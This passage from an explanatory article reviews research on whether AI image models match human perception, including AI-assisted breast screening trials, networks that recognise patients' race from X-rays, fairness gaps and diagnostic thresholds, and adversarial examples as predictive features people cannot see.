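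All of these gains are in reporting what is actually in the picture. Researchers have largely not tested whether a prompt can also make a model report what viewers would see. For the Müller-Lyer lines, it probably can, since the training data includes many descriptions of the illusion and the model can repeat that one line looks longer. That would not tell a designer how much longer a bar in a new poster will look. A proper test would use unfamiliar pictures, measure the strength of each illusion with human viewers, and ask the model both what is in each picture and what viewers would see. It would also need pictures with no illusion, to catch models that always report one.

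The duck-rabbit suggests that a prompt can work when the model's internal numbers support both answers. Networks lack the human answer for the motion effect, so rewording the prompt can't produce it. But Kar produced similar shifts by applying a transformation, derived from the monkey recordings, to the networks' finished features. In principle, a program could apply this step when someone asks how things look and skip it when someone asks where they are.

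Researchers can also combine training with prompting. Li and colleagues' fine-tuning made models much better at following an instruction to use or ignore the picture. Training on pairs of measured and apparent lengths might similarly teach a model to distinguish "is longer" from "looks longer", but researchers would first have to collect viewers' judgments of apparent length.

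## Medical images and patterns that people cannot see

Radiologists' answers are a questionable target for medical software whenever a tissue sample or the later course of the illness can show whether the patient has the disease. A woman who has a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, wants to know whether she has cancer. Software that finds a tumour her radiologist overlooked is correct, even though it disagrees with the radiologist. This differs from a task such as reporting which of two equal bars looks longer to viewers, where a designer may want the model to match human perception.

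### Tumours that radiologists overlook

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report a Swedish trial that randomly divided 105,934 women between two kinds of breast screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI system sorted the mammograms into those for one radiologist and those for two, and helped the radiologists to spot tumours. The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are those that screening missed and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. The researchers also compared the sensitivity of the screening:

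sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers).

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. In both groups, about 15 of every 1,000 women without cancer got a false alarm.

There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, calculated from the sensitivities. Most of the gain in sensitivity therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, some of which might not have caused symptoms for years. However, the gain was in invasive cancers, not in the earliest kind, which has not yet spread into the surrounding tissue.

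Such studies use the confirmed diagnosis as their standard. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a Danish study, defines a positive diagnosis as cancer proven in a tissue sample and a negative one as 24 months without cancer. By that standard, the first radiologist to read each mammogram found 63.7% of the cancers. An answer key based on those first readings would omit more than a third of the cancers and count it as an error when software found them.

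*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* compares an AI system working alone with the first radiologists in the same Danish region. When the system was set to raise about as many false alarms as the radiologists, it flagged 1,273 of 2,033 cancers and the radiologists flagged 1,291. The system flagged more of the interval cancers (117, compared with the radiologists' 39) but fewer of the cancers found at screening. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because radiologists' decisions determined which cancers counted as found at screening. Still, two readers who miss different tumours can find more together than either does alone.

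Radiologists can overlook a tumour that they would easily see if someone pointed it out, so none of these studies shows that the software used a pattern invisible to people. A task that radiologists generally consider impossible provides better evidence of such patterns.

### Recognising race in an X-ray

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. They treat race as a social rather than biological category. They measured performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For the label "Black", this is the probability that a randomly chosen image of a Black patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image of another patient. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

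The networks scored 0.94 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from the hospitals that supplied the training data. They scored 0.91 to 0.98 on chest X-rays from other hospitals, depending on the hospital and the group. On chest CT scans they scored 0.96, and 0.87 to 0.90 when the scans came from elsewhere. They scored 0.81 on mammograms. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* later reported 0.95 for mammograms.

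Gichoya and colleagues then looked for an ordinary explanation of how the networks predicted race. If the networks were detecting body weight, for example, weight and height alone should predict race nearly as well as the image does.

| Information used to predict race | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 |
| Body-mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.57–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and build together | 0.64–0.65 |
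| Chest X-ray without the brightest areas, such as bone | 0.94–0.96 |
| Chest X-ray with no sign of disease | 0.94 |
| Mammogram | 0.78–0.81 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |

A network trained on X-rays with the same mix of diseases in each group scored only 0.75, which fits less well with the other results. Disease may play some part, or that training set may have been too small.

The information about race was also spread across the image. One ninth of an X-ray usually gave almost the same score as the whole. When the researchers filtered out the coarse detail, the networks still predicted race from pictures that radiologists could no longer recognise as X-rays. Predictions were better than chance even with images of 4 × 4 pixels.

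Even when researchers can't explain how a network predicts race from chest X-rays, the signal may come from something other than the patient's body. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that the predictions depend partly on how hospitals take and process the images. *RadDiff* (2026) describes in words how X-rays of White and Asian patients differ, and attributes the predictions largely to such non-biological factors. However, finding a difference between the two sets of images doesn't show that a network used it to predict race.

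In heart scans, too, the signal for race seems to come mostly from something other than the heart. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* traces it in magnetic resonance images mostly to fat under the skin and flaws in the image. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, predictions of age and sex from ultrasound videos remained accurate at another institution, but predictions of race did not. These results may not apply to chest X-rays, where predictions of race remained accurate at other hospitals.

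### Does removing the information make diagnosis fairer?

A network that can recognise race might use it as a shortcut to a diagnosis, as classifiers used the water behind a duck, but it does not necessarily do so. The mammogram study also examined networks trained only to estimate breast density. Classifiers built on these networks predicted race with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.83, and training the density networks on women of different races made no substantial difference. A network can therefore contain information about race even when its task did not evidently require it.

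Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, looked for a connection between such information and unequal errors. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston to detect four conditions, such as an enlarged heart. For each model, they used a linear probe to measure how much it encoded about race, sex and age. For the three diseases, they also calculated

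fairness gap = |share of sick patients missed in group A − share of sick patients missed in group B|.

If a model misses 30% of enlarged hearts in young patients and 10% in old patients, the gap is 20 percentage points.

Models that encoded more about a group tended to have larger gaps. In detecting fluid around the lungs, for example, the correlation for race was 0.71. The researchers then tried training methods intended to break this link. One was Group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with a high loss. Another penalised a network if a second network could predict the patient's group from the first network's internal numbers. In the Boston data, these methods could close a 20-point gap between age groups in detecting enlarged hearts while keeping AUROC similar. But some fairer models gave less reliable probabilities for some groups.

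The improvement often did not carry over to new hospitals. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of a condition and a patient characteristic. In five, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere. Choosing the model that encoded the least about patients' groups gave fairer results at new hospitals, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Removing information about patients' groups seems to help, but a hospital can't rely on a fairness test done somewhere else.

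A simpler remedy is to crop the image. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained diagnostic networks on Boston X-rays cropped to a rectangle around the lungs. On X-rays from a Californian hospital, cropping lowered the AUROC for recognising race from the networks' features (0.623 to 0.593) but barely changed the AUROC for diagnosis (0.742 to 0.738). Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them lowered the AUROC for race further, to 0.566, but also lowered the AUROC for diagnosis, to 0.696.

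Cropping did little to make diagnosis fairer. The average difference between racial groups in diagnostic AUROC fell from 0.078 to 0.068 in California and rose from 0.033 to 0.035 in Boston. The scores for predicting race are much lower than Gichoya and colleagues' because they measure only the information about race that a diagnostic network retained, and the cropped X-ray may still contain far more.

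### One threshold for every patient

Some differences in error rates between groups may have little to do with what a network recognises. Suppose a model scores X-rays from 0 to 100 and flags those above 50. In one group, the healthy patients score 30, 40 and 45 and the sick ones 55 and 65. In another, every score is 8 points higher, so the healthy patients score 38, 48 and 53 and the sick ones 63 and 73. In both groups, the model scores every sick patient above every healthy one, but one healthy patient in the second group gets a false alarm. Raising that group's threshold to 58 would fix this without retraining.

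In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models at two American hospitals. Within each hospital, no model's AUROC differed significantly between racial groups. But false alarm rates differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The typical gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the condition at the first hospital and 6 at the second.

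When the models raised fewer false alarms for a group of patients, they could also miss more of that group's real conditions. Among people under 40 at the first hospital, the models typically raised a false alarm for 13 of 100 X-rays of Hispanic patients and 28 of 100 X-rays of White patients. They also detected fewer of the real conditions in Hispanic patients, 50 of 100 compared with 70 of 100 in White patients.

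Balancing the image encoders' training data by racial category did not reduce the typical gap within hospitals. The gap was 0.096 when the encoders had trained on equal numbers of X-rays from each category, and 0.089 when they had trained on the natural mix. It was 0.093 for an encoder with random weights, which had learned nothing about race or disease. However, the final classifiers, which turn an encoder's numbers into a diagnosis, still learned from unbalanced data.

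Lotfinia and colleagues recommend checking the thresholds before retraining a model, though they did not test new thresholds. They caution that a non-significant difference in AUROC may still be real. At the first hospital, the typical difference was 0.060, but a difference would usually have had to be about 0.082 for the test to detect it.

Their results may explain part of what Yang and colleagues found, since a gap in missed cases between groups also depends on the threshold. But setting a separate threshold for each race would mean explicitly using race in the diagnosis. Lotter avoided this by setting separate thresholds for different X-ray views of the chest, which reduced the underdiagnosis of some groups.

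### Patterns that predict without making sense to people

Ordinary photographs also contain useful patterns that people can't see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) examines why a change too small for a person to notice can make a network mislabel a picture. The paper argues that the networks are responding to patterns that really do predict the label. Many researchers had regarded such errors as flukes of training.

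Their definition of a useful pattern doesn't mention people at all. Let *y* be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let *f* be a measurement of the picture. Then

usefulness of *f* = average of *y* × *f* over all pictures.

Suppose that *f* is +1 for 70% of cats and −1 for the other 30%, with the signs reversed for dogs. Its usefulness is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, whether it measures the shape of the ears or a faint pattern that nobody has a word for. Training rewards both equally, but a tiny change to the picture can reverse the sign of *f* if it measures the faint pattern and not if it measures ear shape.

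To test this, the researchers made a training set whose labels look wrong to people. They altered each photograph in a way that people would not notice but that made an existing network give it a different label. They then relabelled the photograph to match. A photograph that plainly shows a dog might now have the label "cat". The researchers trained a new network only on these pictures, then tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

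The new network classified the ordinary photographs with good accuracy, even though everything a person could see in its training pictures pointed to the wrong answer. It must have learned "cat" from the faint patterns, and those patterns must also occur in real photographs of cats. A network that uses them is therefore not simply mistaken, even though no person would accept them as evidence. Communications of the ACM quotes Ilyas as calling this "a fundamental misalignment between humans and machine-learning models".

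The researchers also did the reverse, rebuilding the training pictures to keep mainly the patterns that survive small changes. A network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way was much harder to mislead, so this weakness, like the bias towards texture, depends partly on the data. But this does not explain every such error. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes errors that exploit predictive patterns from errors that do not directly use any.

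### Artefacts and unfair comparisons

A pattern can predict the label and still be misleading about the world. Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, argues that some patterns that only machines detect may be real properties of things, while others may be artefacts of the way networks process images. Lens flare is a familiar artefact that puts bright spots in photographs taken towards the sun. It would be a mistake to count these spots as lamps in the scene, but someone who understands lenses can use them to work out where the sun was.

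Buckner concludes that discarding all such patterns would waste information, but trusting them without knowing their origin would be dangerous. For example, *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes models that predicted pneumonia by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from. This works as long as one hospital in the data has more pneumonia patients than another, but it provides no information about the patient's lungs.

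Chaz Firestone, a psychologist, questions how researchers establish that people can't see a pattern. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), he argues that people and machines often take different tests. An image classifier has to pick from a fixed list of labels, while a person can say that a picture shows nothing. A person may also miss a faint change only because human eyes aren't sharp enough, so the miss is little evidence of how the brain would interpret the change.

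In *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone showed people pictures that look like abstract patterns but that networks had labelled as familiar objects. When asked to guess which of two labels the machine had given, people usually chose correctly. So at least some of these errors come from a resemblance that people can also see.

But recognising a resemblance is much easier when someone has suggested it, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have found it unaided. It is also weak evidence about the changes in Ilyas and colleagues' pictures, which were nearly impossible to see. Radiologists have no reason to learn to identify race from X-rays in their ordinary work. A fair test would let them practise on as many labelled examples as is practical and then choose from the same racial categories as the network, though they might still fail.

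### Whether a hidden pattern should count

People can't judge these patterns by looking, so a hospital has to ask whether a pattern still predicts the disease where the model will be used, and whether the model should be allowed to use it.

Answering the first question requires local images with confirmed diagnoses. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review, reports that models lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly clear) when tested outside the places they were developed. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, a researcher on the Boston X-ray study, advises hospitals to train models on their own data when they have enough. A model that relies on the hospital shortcut for pneumonia would fail this check at a third hospital. The Swedish screening passed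 it in Sweden, but a clinic with different equipment or patients would have to check again.

A pattern can pass the first check and still be improper to use. Models recognized race in images from several American hospitals, and race may well predict some diagnoses there, for instance because poverty affects both health and access to doctors. But a model that lowers its estimate of disease because of a patient's race could leave a sick person untreated, even if its average accuracy improves. When a trait directly affects risk, as sex does for breast cancer, Yang and colleagues argue that a model should rely on it as much as the real effect justifies. They leave the decision about whether to use race as a stand-in for something like poverty to those who deploy the model.

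People cannot judge a pattern they have not identified, but a hospital can still check its effects by comparing missed diagnoses and false alarms between groups of patients. Gichoya and colleagues recommend these comparisons, and therefore want medical image collections to include patients' self-reported race where possible. Of the six public chest X-ray collections that Lotfinia and colleagues used, only two include it.
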